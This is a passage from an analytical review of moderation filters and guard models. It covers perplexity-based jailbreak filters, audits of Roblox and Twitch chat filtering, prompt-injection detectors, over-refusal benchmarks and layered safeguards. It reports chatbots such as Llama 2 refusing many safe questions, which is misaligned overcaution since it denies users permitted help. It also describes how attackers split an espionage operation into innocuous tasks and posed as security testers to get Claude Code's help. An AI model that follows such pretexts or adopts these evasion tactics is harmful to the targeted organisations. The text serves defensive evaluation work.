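Pratap and colleagues claim that the attacks had lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt, so no threshold could catch them without rejecting most harmless traffic. This is plausible, but they did not test the filter on harmless traffic, and they report no perplexity scores for either group when describing the result. Alon and Kamfonas found that handwritten jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary prompts. Similar scores are enough to explain why the filter missed the attacks, even if the attacks did not score lower than harmless prompts.

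The audit attributes the result to how the filter was deployed rather than how it was designed, which seems fair. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported in 2023 that their method did not detect handwritten jailbreaks, so a developer who installs it to stop them is misusing it.

### Which harmless texts does the filter flag?

While a fluent harmful request passes, the filter can stop a clumsy harmless one. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores among harmless prompts that contained:

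- programming code
- mathematical expressions
- words in languages other than English
- misspelled English
- unusual symbols.

The effect was strongest for single words and short phrases. The Google team expects the same problem with code, mathematics and web addresses, and doubts that one threshold can suit texts on every subject.

An improbable token raises the perplexity of a short prompt more than that of a long one, because a short prompt has fewer other tokens to balance it. Suppose every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 10. Changing one token's probability to 0.0001 raises the perplexity of a four-token prompt to about 56. In a 100-token prompt, the same change raises it only to about 10.7.

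These false alarms would be more likely for users who paste error messages, type quickly on a phone or write in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data than for users who write careful English. An embezzler in a finance department probably writes careful English and so is less likely to be flagged.

The false alarm rate depends on the prompts and the threshold. Alon and Kamfonas don't report it for a simple threshold, but their F2 scores allow an estimate. If a threshold of 400 caught nearly all the machine-made attacks, it must also have flagged about 260 of the roughly 26,000 harmless prompts in the test set, or 1 per cent. A threshold of 1,000 would have flagged only a few dozen.

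If one prompt in 1,000 carried an adversarial suffix, a filter with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would raise about ten false alarms for every attack, even if it caught them all.

Jain and colleagues found much higher rates on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, where the whole-text filter flagged 6.29 per cent on average and the windowed filter 8.87 per cent. They considered it untenable to reject about one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

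### How much depends on the scoring model?

The averages in Jain and colleagues' test don't show how widely the results varied between the models that calculated the perplexity. The table shows the percentage of harmless instructions that each filter flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole-text filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06 | 14.78 |
| Falcon | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Guanaco | 5.71 | 16.15 |
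| ChatGLM | 4.35 | 2.48 |
| MPT | 7.58 | 7.08 |

The windowed filter flagged more than six times as many harmless instructions with Guanaco as with ChatGLM, even though the researchers used the same instructions for every model and chose each threshold by the same rule. With all five models, the filter let through the plain harmful requests used to set its threshold, so choosing the model with the fewest false alarms would flag fewer harmless instructions but still catch none of those requests.

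A perplexity score means little unless the reader knows which model produced it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* criticises scores from large language models because they are hard to interpret and can't be compared across models. It proposes an N-gram model instead, which estimates a token's probability from how often it follows the few tokens before it in a large collection of text. This filter is easier to inspect because anyone can look up which rare combination caused a high score. However, common combinations of words still get low scores, whatever the writer's intent.

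A more promising idea is to choose a model whose training data make the harmful cases improbable. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this to detect intruders in a computer network. It trains a model on logs of normal activity, scores each new log entry in the context of earlier ones, and flags any entry whose perplexity exceeds a threshold as a possible attack. The method assumes that attacks differ from normal use in vocabulary, syntax or sequence of events.

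That assumption is reasonable for logs, because an intruder often has to run commands that a machine's usual users don't. It is much weaker for requests to a chatbot. If a bank trained a model on its employees' ordinary requests, an embezzler's question about audits might stand out in a department where nobody normally asked about them. But so would an honest employee's first question about a new subject. And if the embezzler worked with auditors every day, his questions would look normal.

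In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) reverse the method. They train a small language model only on adult and harmful text, so low perplexity is a warning sign that a text resembles this material. They aim to remove such pages from the multilingual web text that developers use to train language models.

This method accounts for harm, unlike an ordinary perplexity filter. But the score only measures how closely a text resembles the harmful examples the researchers collected. There is no reason to expect a model trained on pornographic and abusive web pages to give a low perplexity to a courteous request about an audit. To catch that request, someone would have to collect many requests for help with fraud and train the model on them.

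Even then, fluency alone would lower the score, because honest and dishonest accountants write similar sentences. A developer could correct for this by comparing two models, one trained on ordinary requests and the other on fraudulent ones. If a 12-token request has a perplexity of 30 under the ordinary model and 20 under the fraud model, the fraud model assigns it (30/20)^12, or about 130, times the probability that the ordinary model does.

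If fraud is rare enough, the request is still probably legitimate. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, and each model accurately describes its kind of request, the chance that this one is fraudulent is about 1.3 per cent.

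## What do audits and incidents in live services show?

Researchers chose or wrote most of the texts in the tests described so far. In a live service, users decide what to write, and the filter works alongside human moderators, user reports and account bans. Two audits examined live filters, one on the gaming platform Roblox and one on the streaming platform Twitch. Each platform uses its own filter, so the results don't measure Detoxify, Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint, but they can show whether other companies' filters have similar weaknesses.

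### What got past Roblox's chat filter?

Roblox hosts games made by its users, and many of its players are children. When its filter rejects part of a chat message, Roblox replaces that part with hash signs before other players see it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) reports an audit of chat in four popular games by the University of Arizona and Arizona State University. Each game had settings for players aged 9 and over and 13 and over.

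Roblox gives outsiders no access to chat as text. The team therefore joined public servers, recorded the chat window on video and used character-recognition software to turn the video into text. The 336 hours of video, from 2024 and 2025, contained 2,040,839 lines from 105,214 users. The software recovered about 92 per cent of the messages in a sample that people had also transcribed by hand.

Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 lines, or 4.3 per cent. This figure is approximate, because the software often misread the hash signs as letters or digits. The researchers did not check how many masked lines were harmless, so the audit gives no false positive rate.

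To find out what the filter had let through, the team divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines, and two people labelled a random sample. They judged 287 of 1,967 English blocks (14.6 per cent) unsafe for minors. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 13 and 16 per cent.

The 14.6 per cent figure is not the filter's miss rate, which we could calculate only if we knew how many harmful messages it stopped. "Unsafe" is also a broad label. In the written instructions the team gave a language model for the same task, both grooming and mild swearing such as "damn" count as clearly unsafe.

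That model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then sorted the full collection. The researchers read 440 of the conversations it had labeled unsafe with high confidence, stopping in each category when they found no new kinds of violation. They confirmed the label for 322 of them. The table adds up the confirmed and rejected conversations in each category, because two of the published reading counts don't match the total.

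| Category | Conversations read | Confirmed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 80 | 54 |
| Sexual content | 80 | 39 |
| Bullying and harassment | 60 | 51 |
| Threats and violence | 60 | 49 |
| Hate speech | 40 | 29 |
| Profanity | 40 | 32 |
| Moving the conversation to another platform | 40 | 37 |
| Requests for personal information | 20 | 17 |
| Self-harm | 20 | 14 |
| All | 440 | 322 |

Kaushik and Hasan conclude that grooming was the dominant kind of harm. The table can't support that, because they read more conversations about grooming than about most other subjects. In the model's count, profanity and bullying were both more common than grooming.

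The audit also combines two kinds of failure. Some messages were openly offensive and passed because the writer had altered the spelling. Others disguised a harmful aim in ordinary words. The researchers give examples of both but don't count them separately, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe content had disguised intent.

### Why does harm spread over several messages escape?

In one conversation from the audit, a player wanted to see another player, someone asked for an address, and the first player proposed meeting that day. Roblox masked one line and left the others visible. Most of those lines would be unremarkable in a chat between school friends. A reader can see the danger only by reading them together and considering that the players may be strangers.

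Weak clues can add up. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves grooming, and four kinds of personal question are each three times as common in grooming as in other conversations. After one such question, the chance of grooming is still only about 0.3 per cent. If the four questions are independent clues, all four together raise it to about 7.5 per cent.

A filter that examines one message at a time can only make the first calculation. If it flagged every personal question, about 997 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. Passing all four questions would be reasonable if each were judged alone, but it would be a poor decision about the conversation as a whole.

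Masking a single line may not help much either, because the surrounding lines can reveal what it said. Kaushik and Hasan describe a racist exchange in which Roblox masked part of the last message, but readers could still work out the insult from the context.

The researchers infer from such cases that Roblox mostly checks messages separately, though they could not inspect the filter. It sometimes masks whole phrases, so it is evidently more than a list of banned words. But a filter can use the context within a message without using the messages around it.

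Their second inference, that Roblox takes little account of a user's record, is weaker. A small number of users sent most of the masked messages. The team also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had already masked, and many of them reworded what they had said. However, a recording of public chat doesn't show warnings, later suspensions or human reviews. Roblox does suspend users, and Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes research with the company that found longer suspensions made users less likely to misbehave again.

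### How has Roblox responded?

Kaushik and Hasan were still sharing their findings with Roblox when they wrote the paper, and they report no reply from the company. Help Net Security's news report on the audit, *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, does not include one either.

Responding earlier to a lawsuit from Louisiana's attorney general, Roblox (2025) said that no system is perfect and that bad actors adapt to evade detection, including by trying to take users to other platforms. This is a fair point about people who deliberately test the filter, but it does not explain the conversations in which nobody seems to have been trying to evade anything.

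Roblox has accepted a similar criticism of its checks on game scenes. In Knutsson's *Roblox is changing online safety with AI*, the company's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, says that systems which moderate one object at a time can lack context and miss harmful combinations. The tool he was introducing examines a scene's avatars, objects and text together, but only at a single moment, so detecting a conversation that turns harmful over ten minutes is a different problem.

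The company has also changed its chat since the researchers began recording:

- **Age groups.** Maruccia, in *Roblox will now restrict chat by age group, verified with selfie-based scans*, describes a system that estimates players' ages from selfies and limits chat with strangers to people in the same age group. But Moon (2026), in *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child safety lapses*, reports that Australia's safety regulator found adults could still contact children.
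- **Rephrasing.** According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches AI-powered chat system that automatically rephrases inappropriate messages*, Roblox now rewrites some profanity instead of masking it. The company says that early tests of the system cut missed attempts to share personal information by a factor of 20.

A twentyfold reduction could mean that the miss rate fell from 40 to 2 per cent or from 2 to 0.1 per cent. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, gives a detection rate of up to 98 per cent for attempts to share personal information in English. The audit did not measure how many attempts the filter stopped, so it doesn't contradict that figure.

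Even a filter with a 98 per cent detection rate would miss a lot on a platform as large as Roblox. ESA, the trade association for the American games industry, says that Roblox monitors an average of 6 billion chat messages a day. If one message in 1,000 were an attempt to share personal information, the filter would miss 120,000 attempts daily. The audit collected only about as many messages as Roblox handles in half a minute. They came from just four games, so the audit's percentages may not apply to the rest of the platform.

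### How did Twitch's AutoMod do on hate without slurs?

AutoMod is a machine-learning tool that holds back unwanted messages from viewers in Twitch's live chat. Streamers can choose which categories it covers and how strict it is. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod's discrimination and slur filters, mostly at the strictest setting.

The researchers opened their own channels, hidden from other viewers, and used three automated accounts. The first sent chat messages, the second recorded what an ordinary viewer would see, and the third received AutoMod's notices of which messages it had held and why. Unlike the Roblox team, they knew exactly which messages the filter had received, so they could calculate recall and false positive rates.

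They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets: SBIC, ToxiGen, the Implicit Hate Corpus and DynaHate. Hartmann and colleagues also used SBIC and ToxiGen in their audit. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains Twitter posts, and DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
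|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19 | 9 |
| DynaHate | 41 | 41 |
| ToxiGen | 7 | 2 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 22 | 16 |

AutoMod let through 93 to 94 per cent of the hateful messages in the two datasets of implicit hate. On DynaHate, it flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so a flag was no evidence that a message was hateful.

Many of the posts AutoMod missed were clearly hateful, not borderline. For SBIC, the team counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, yet 81 per cent of these posts passed. For ToxiGen, it chose hateful statements that another classifier had confidently identified as toxic. Stricter settings helped little on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where AutoMod caught 5.3 per cent at its most lenient active setting and 6.4 per cent at its strictest.

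A language model found no swear words in 89.8 per cent of the missed messages. Shukla and colleagues treat all of these as implicit hate, which is too broad, because a message can be openly hostile without a swear word. But the result suggested that AutoMod depended on particular words, and the team tested this directly.

### What happened when the researchers added slurs?

The team took 110 SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed and checked by hand that each was offensive but contained no slur. A program then replaced the ordinary name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod caught all 110 altered posts.

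This paired design isolates reliance on words better than a comparison between benchmarks, which differ in more than their vocabulary. The stereotype, the rest of the sentence and the label stay the same in each pair, so the new word must have changed the decision. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AutoMod's decisions did not change when the team sent messages in a different order.

The test also fills a gap in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, who did not add words to the hateful texts that the services had missed.

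A slur makes a hateful post worse, so a human moderator would also be more likely to remove it. The test shows that a slur was enough to get these posts flagged, but not that AutoMod ignores everything else. The researchers could have learned more by putting the same slurs into harmless sentences, such as a quotation in a history lesson.

Second, some messages never reached AutoMod. They disappeared without a notice, and the team suspects that Twitch blocks them earlier with a list of banned words. Many of them contained well-known slurs. The list may therefore have caught some of the 110 altered posts, in which case the test measured the list and AutoMod together. The distinction matters little to viewers, but it does matter to a developer checking whether the machine-learning model has learned a shortcut.

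In a separate test, the team picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and asked GPT-4o to write harmless sentences around them, including one saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5 per cent at its strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words when a writer clearly uses them in an empowering way.

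Shukla and colleagues also tested whether surrounding messages affected AutoMod's decisions. It caught 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is more direct evidence of message-by-message screening than the Roblox team could get. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so the test did not cover harm that builds up over a conversation.

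The team told Twitch about its findings before publishing them and reports receiving no reply. The team also praises AutoMod for giving streamers more control than most platforms do.

### How did spies pass off an attack as security testing?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which users lied about their purpose. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The company attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

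The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude carried them out without context about the wider purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

The cover story was plausible because security firms do test their clients' defences by attacking them, and honest testers and attackers often use the same words. The client's permission would have distinguished a real test from an attack, but nobody can verify that permission from the wording of a request.

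Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It does not say which system detected the attack, how long the operators had been active before that, or whether a filter had flagged any of their earlier requests. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. This suggests that the pattern of activity led to the detection, but Anthropic doesn't explain this in detail. It then investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. It has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and is developing ways to detect such operations earlier.

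The case shows that this pretext can work against a model trained to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't show how often the pretext works, because Anthropic doesn't say how many other attackers tried it and failed. Anthropic also doesn't say how many honest testers describe their work in the same way, so we can't calculate how suspicious to be of the claim. The case doesn't test toxicity classifiers, perplexity filters or moderation endpoints, since Anthropic does not report running any of them on the requests.

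The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which had a reason to stress how quickly it responded and argues that Claude's abilities are crucial for cyber defence. But its admission that spies had deceived its model is more believable, because admitting this made the company look bad.

Anthropic has since published a larger threat report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and related reports, lists 37 of Anthropic's threat-group labels for this report, compared with one for the 2025 campaign. The list does not show whether any of these groups also posed as security testers.

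## Can lower thresholds, retraining or several filters together close the gap?

When a filter misses disguised requests, lowering its threshold is easier than retraining it on new examples or adding other filters. But on Twitch, AutoMod's strictest setting caught hardly any more implicit hate than its most lenient active one.

### When does a lower threshold help?

A lower threshold helps only if the tool gives disguised requests higher scores than most harmless ones. ShieldGemma did this in the ExpGuard test, where a lower threshold would have raised its recall from about 10 per cent to 55 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

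If a tool's scores are distributed the same way for harmful and harmless requests, a threshold low enough to catch 60 per cent of the harmful ones also flags 60 per cent of the harmless ones, which is no better than flagging requests at random.

Even a tool that separates the two groups fairly well produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a lower threshold gives a recall of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent:

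- The tool catches 600 harmful requests and misses 400.
- It also flags 5 per cent of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 49,950.
- Its precision is 600 / 50,550, or about 1.2 per cent.

Reviewers would read about 84 flagged requests for every harmful one they found. Reading all the flagged requests would take about 840 hours at a minute each. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.06 per cent for half the flags to be correct at the same recall.

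Hate speech on Twitter was almost as rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful. They also ran Perspective and several open classifiers on the tweets. In every language, any threshold that caught much of the hate also flagged a great deal of harmless text. GPT-5.1, a much newer language model, had the same problem. Many false alarms came from swearing and aggressive language that did not target a protected group. Such tweets made up 38 per cent of the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent.

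The scores were still useful for deciding what to read first. About half the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2 per cent. About one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using classifiers to order a queue and having people make the decisions. The other half of the hateful tweets were in the remaining 96.8 per cent, at a rate of about one in 670. The study does not show whether these were mostly the implicit ones.

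A detector can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic texts. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested detectors on Reddit texts from fans of otome games, a type of romance game. Perspective caught 39 per cent of the toxic texts, and a quarter of the texts it flagged were toxic. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 6 per cent, and 17 per cent of the texts it flagged were toxic. Yet omni-moderation was more accurate overall, at 95 per cent to Perspective's 93, because it flagged so few texts.

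False alarms can lead developers to raise a threshold. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a Brazilian customer's complaint that a time clock had failed to register some employees. The moderation endpoint flagged the complaint with a violence score of 35.6 per cent, probably because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means "to hit". The developer now blocks only scores above 50 per cent, so the developer's bot also accepts any harmful message scoring between the old threshold and the new one.

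### What do tests of over-blocking show?

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, with 25 in each of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about video games. It also contains 200 unsafe questions, written by slightly changing the safe ones, for instance by replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

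Röttger and colleagues used the questions to test chatbots' own refusals, not separate filters. With its original built-in instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. A model from Mistral refused almost none of them, but it also answered more of the unsafe questions than any other model tested. Adding safety instructions raised its full refusals of safe questions from 0.8 to 9.6 per cent. The researchers blame the refusals of safe questions on "lexical overfitting", meaning the models are too sensitive to particular words.

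Recent guard models do much better on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8 per cent for a model called Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4 per cent for its own model, LR-Guard. The difference is two of 250 safe questions, too few to show which model is better.

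Rates of this size still matter on a busy service. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another test of over-blocking, and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions. At the second rate, Llama Guard would reject about 13,700 of every million ordinary requests.

Prompt-injection detectors have had a more serious problem. They look for text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions, and such text often contains words like "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, and picked out 113 trigger words typical of attacks. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of these words. These prompts make up the NotInject test, which includes questions like whether a programmer can ignore a warning. The table gives the percentage of each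 kind of text that a tool classified correctly.

| Tool | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 5.6 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |

The first three tools caught over 90 per cent of attacks but flagged nearly every harmless prompt with a trigger word. They also flagged about two thirds or more of the harmless prompts without one, so trigger words can't be their only problem. ProtectAIv2 is better evidence of reliance on trigger words, because it passed 86 per cent of harmless prompts without them but only 57 per cent of those with them.

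Newer guard models make fewer of these mistakes, but some still make more of them when a prompt contains more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite model flagged 1.77 per cent of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from zero to 3.54 per cent.

ShieldGemma flagged none of them, but this does not prove that it interpreted the prompts correctly, since a tool that rarely flags anything will do well on a test of only harmless text. It also flagged almost no harmless prompts in the ExpGuard test. However, *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models raised false alarms much more often than they missed harm. Different thresholds or instructions might explain the conflict, so a developer needs to measure both kinds of error with the service's own settings.

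### Why do false alarms and misses have the same cause?

A filter that relies on alarming words can score a harmless text higher than a harmful one, and then no threshold classifies both correctly. For example, a filter might give 0.7 to any text with an alarming word and 0.1 to any other. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags a question about killing a Python process and passes the embezzler's request for a note to keep the auditors from asking about missing money. Raising the threshold to 0.8 passes both, and lowering it to 0.05 flags both.

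In tests on Twitch, AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of the harmless sentences that GPT-4o had written around sensitive words, yet it missed 110 hateful posts until the researchers added slurs to them.

The shared cause does not explain every error. A moderation endpoint with no category for fraud will pass a fraud request however accurately it represents the request's meaning. Llama Guard 3 missed 72 per cent of the attacks in Li and Liu's comparison but flagged almost no harmless prompts with trigger words, so reliance on those words can't explain its misses. It is a general safety model, and many of the injections may fall outside its definition of unsafe content.

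### What does retraining gain?

Retraining can change which texts score highest, whereas a new threshold only changes how high a text must score to be flagged. Training on specialist examples raised ExpGuard's F1 on specialist prompts by eight points, but it had only a small lead over WildGuard on public test sets. Gunturi and colleagues' results on implicit hate speech don't show whether a retrained network would detect an unfamiliar stereotype on another platform.

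Adding only harmful examples can make a tool more suspicious of harmless text. Li and Liu measured this while training their own injection detector, InjecGuard. They first trained it on public datasets, then added a few hundred attacks in formats that those datasets neglected, such as emails and tables. Finally, they looked for the words that the model had wrongly learned to fear:

1. They gave the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the model flagged revealed a bias.
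2. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless prompts using combinations of the flagged tokens.
3. They added these prompts to the training data and trained the model again from the beginning.

The table shows the percentage of texts that the model classified correctly after each stage.

| Training data | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
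| With added attacks | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| With added attacks and harmless prompts | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

The extra attacks improved detection by about six points but lowered the score on harmless prompts with trigger words by eleven points. The harmless examples more than reversed that loss without reducing detection. A standard method for discouraging shortcuts did less well, because it cut detection to 65.5 per cent.

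The 87.3 per cent may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training prompts and the NotInject test, apparently from the same instructions. But the model also improved on harmless prompts from other sources. *CAPTURE* (2025) uses the same kind of training for particular subjects, with separate small models for programming, films and shares.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a less successful attempt to reduce both kinds of error. Its developers wanted their guard model to recognise harmful requests in obfuscated text, which is text altered to hide its content. Over six rounds of added data and one change to the training objective, better detection of these requests repeatedly led to more blocking of harmless obfuscated ones, or less blocking of harmless ones led to worse detection. The model also flagged far more harmless chatbot answers in unfamiliar data, with the rate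 rising from 4.3 per cent in a set used during development to 56.3 per cent in a set the developers had held back.

Retraining on disguised requests also requires someone to find or write them. OpenAI's method of choosing texts by their current scores rarely selects a harmful request that scores near zero, so the examples would have to come from elsewhere, such as user reports, investigations or specialists.

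### Do several filters catch more than one?

Suppose three filters each catch 10 per cent of disguised requests and flag 2 per cent of harmless ones, and a developer blocks anything that any of them flags. The share of each kind that gets blocked depends on how often the filters flag the same requests.

| | Decisions are independent | All three flag the same texts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | 10% |
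| Harmless requests flagged | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% | 2% |

Combining independent filters catches more harm, but a flagged request is no more likely to be harmful. In a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, one filter would catch 100 and raise 19,980 false alarms, a precision of 0.50 per cent. Three independent filters would catch 271 and raise about 58,750 false alarms, a precision of 0.46 per cent.

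A developer could instead block a request only if two filters agree, as one reply in the forum thread suggests. Two independent filters would raise only about 400 false alarms but catch just 10 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

Most real pairs probably fall between full overlap and independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the share of harmful texts that two filters both miss, where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

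p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each miss 90 per cent, together they catch 19 per cent when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, 14.5 per cent when it is 0.5 and 10 per cent when it is 1.

Several filters together can catch at most the sum of what each catches alone. In the ExpGuard test, Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint together caught at most about eight of roughly 1,270 harmful prompts, or 0.6 per cent.

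These tools also tend to agree with one another. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored five million American political tweets with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with OpenAI's. The closer match with Detoxify is unsurprising, since Unitary trained it on Jigsaw's data. But these correlations cover all the tweets, including openly abusive ones, so they don't measure how often the tools miss the same disguised hostility.

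Tools that work in different ways may miss fewer of the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports results for 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language-model judges let the same 5.2 per cent through, compared with 1.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. With a set of fixed rules and one judge, 1.3 per cent got past both, which is close to the rate expected if their errors were independent.

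Adding safeguards can quickly increase false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older open chatbot, and set four of them to block only 1 per cent of a collection of ordinary instructions. After measuring each safeguard separately, they estimated that all seven together would refuse 60 per cent of harmless test prompts. When they ran the seven in sequence, the system refused 83 per cent. The estimate may have been too low because some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it. Many of the test prompts probably resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

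### When is a cheap filter useful as a first pass?

Cheap filters are fast, and much abuse is undisguised. In Li and Liu's measurements, InjecGuard took about 15 milliseconds to check a text, compared with 787 for Llama Guard 3 and 7,907 for GPT-4o. A platform that checks every chat message before delivery can't make users wait eight seconds for each one, or pay for a large model to check millions of harmless messages.

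The American delivery company DoorDash has used a cheap filter in this way to screen messages between customers and couriers. Pereira (2025), in *SafeChat*, an article on the company's engineering blog, describes the first version:

1. A free moderation API scored every message. DoorDash set the threshold extremely low, so that the API cleared only messages with very low scores. These made up about 90 per cent of the total.
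2. A fast language model checked the rest and left about 0.2 per cent for the last step.
3. A slower, more precise model scored those messages from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored 4 or more in at least two categories, the courier could cancel the order.

After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million records, which it used to train its own model to replace the first two steps. That model now handles 99.8 per cent of messages alone, usually within 300 milliseconds. Messages it flags can take up to three seconds.

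DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity incidents have fallen by 50 per cent since the launch. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from the company, and Pereira describes no comparison group to separate the filter's effect from other changes. The article also gives no miss rate.

The system also needs regular maintenance. ZenML's *AI-Powered Content Moderation Platform for Real-Time Marketplace Safety* (2026), a summary of a later account of the system, says that DoorDash retrained its model nine times as safety staff reported messages that had evaded it, some containing abbreviations. It also says that the system handles over 4 million messages a day and passes less than 10 per cent of them to the language model. That could be far more than the 0.2 per cent in Pereira's article, and the summary does not explain the difference.

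A low-compute first filter suits DoorDash's categories because profanity, threats and sexual content usually involve recognisable words. It is much riskier for disguised intent, because the more precise model never receives the messages that the first filter clears. If disguised requests have the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, a first filter that clears 90 per cent of harmless messages also clears 90 per cent of disguised ones. The system can then catch at most 10 per cent of disguised requests, however good the last model is.

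A developer can avoid this limit by using the cheap filter only to block open abuse quickly and sending everything else to a better model, but this gives up most of the savings. A cheaper compromise is to send the better model a random sample of the cleared messages. On DoorDash's traffic, a sample of one in 1,000 would mean about 4,000 extra checks a day. If one cleared message in 1,000 had a disguised harmful aim, the sample would contain about four of them. Sampling would stop very little harm directly, but if the better model or a human reviewer detected those messages, the developer could use them to estimate the miss rate and as new examples for retraining.

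## Do models that judge the whole request do better?

Guard models usually detect far more harmful requests than toxicity classifiers do, as the ExpGuard results showed. But they cost more to run, many of their published scores come from easy tests, and they still classify a text without information about who sent it.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Suppose that a bank wants to screen its employees' requests to a chatbot. A guard model could do this in four steps:

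1. The bank writes a policy. It tells the model to flag requests for help hiding a transaction, an error or a loss from an auditor, and to pass requests for help preparing for an audit.
2. The bank's software joins the policy, the employee's message and an instruction about the form of the answer into one long text, and sends it to the model.
3. The software reads the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, it can turn these into a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.
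4. The software compares the score with a threshold and blocks the message, passes it or sends it to a reviewer.

The request for a note to keep the auditors from asking about missing money uses only polite words, but it fits the first part of this policy. A toxicity classifier can't take the policy into account because it has no input for one.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes models that return their verdicts in different formats. Meta's Llama Guard 4 returns "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a code for one of 14 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline texts. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns yes or no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard returns a label with a written reason, which can show a reviewer how the model interpreted the policy, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that the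 verdict is right.

### Fixed policies and policies the developer can change

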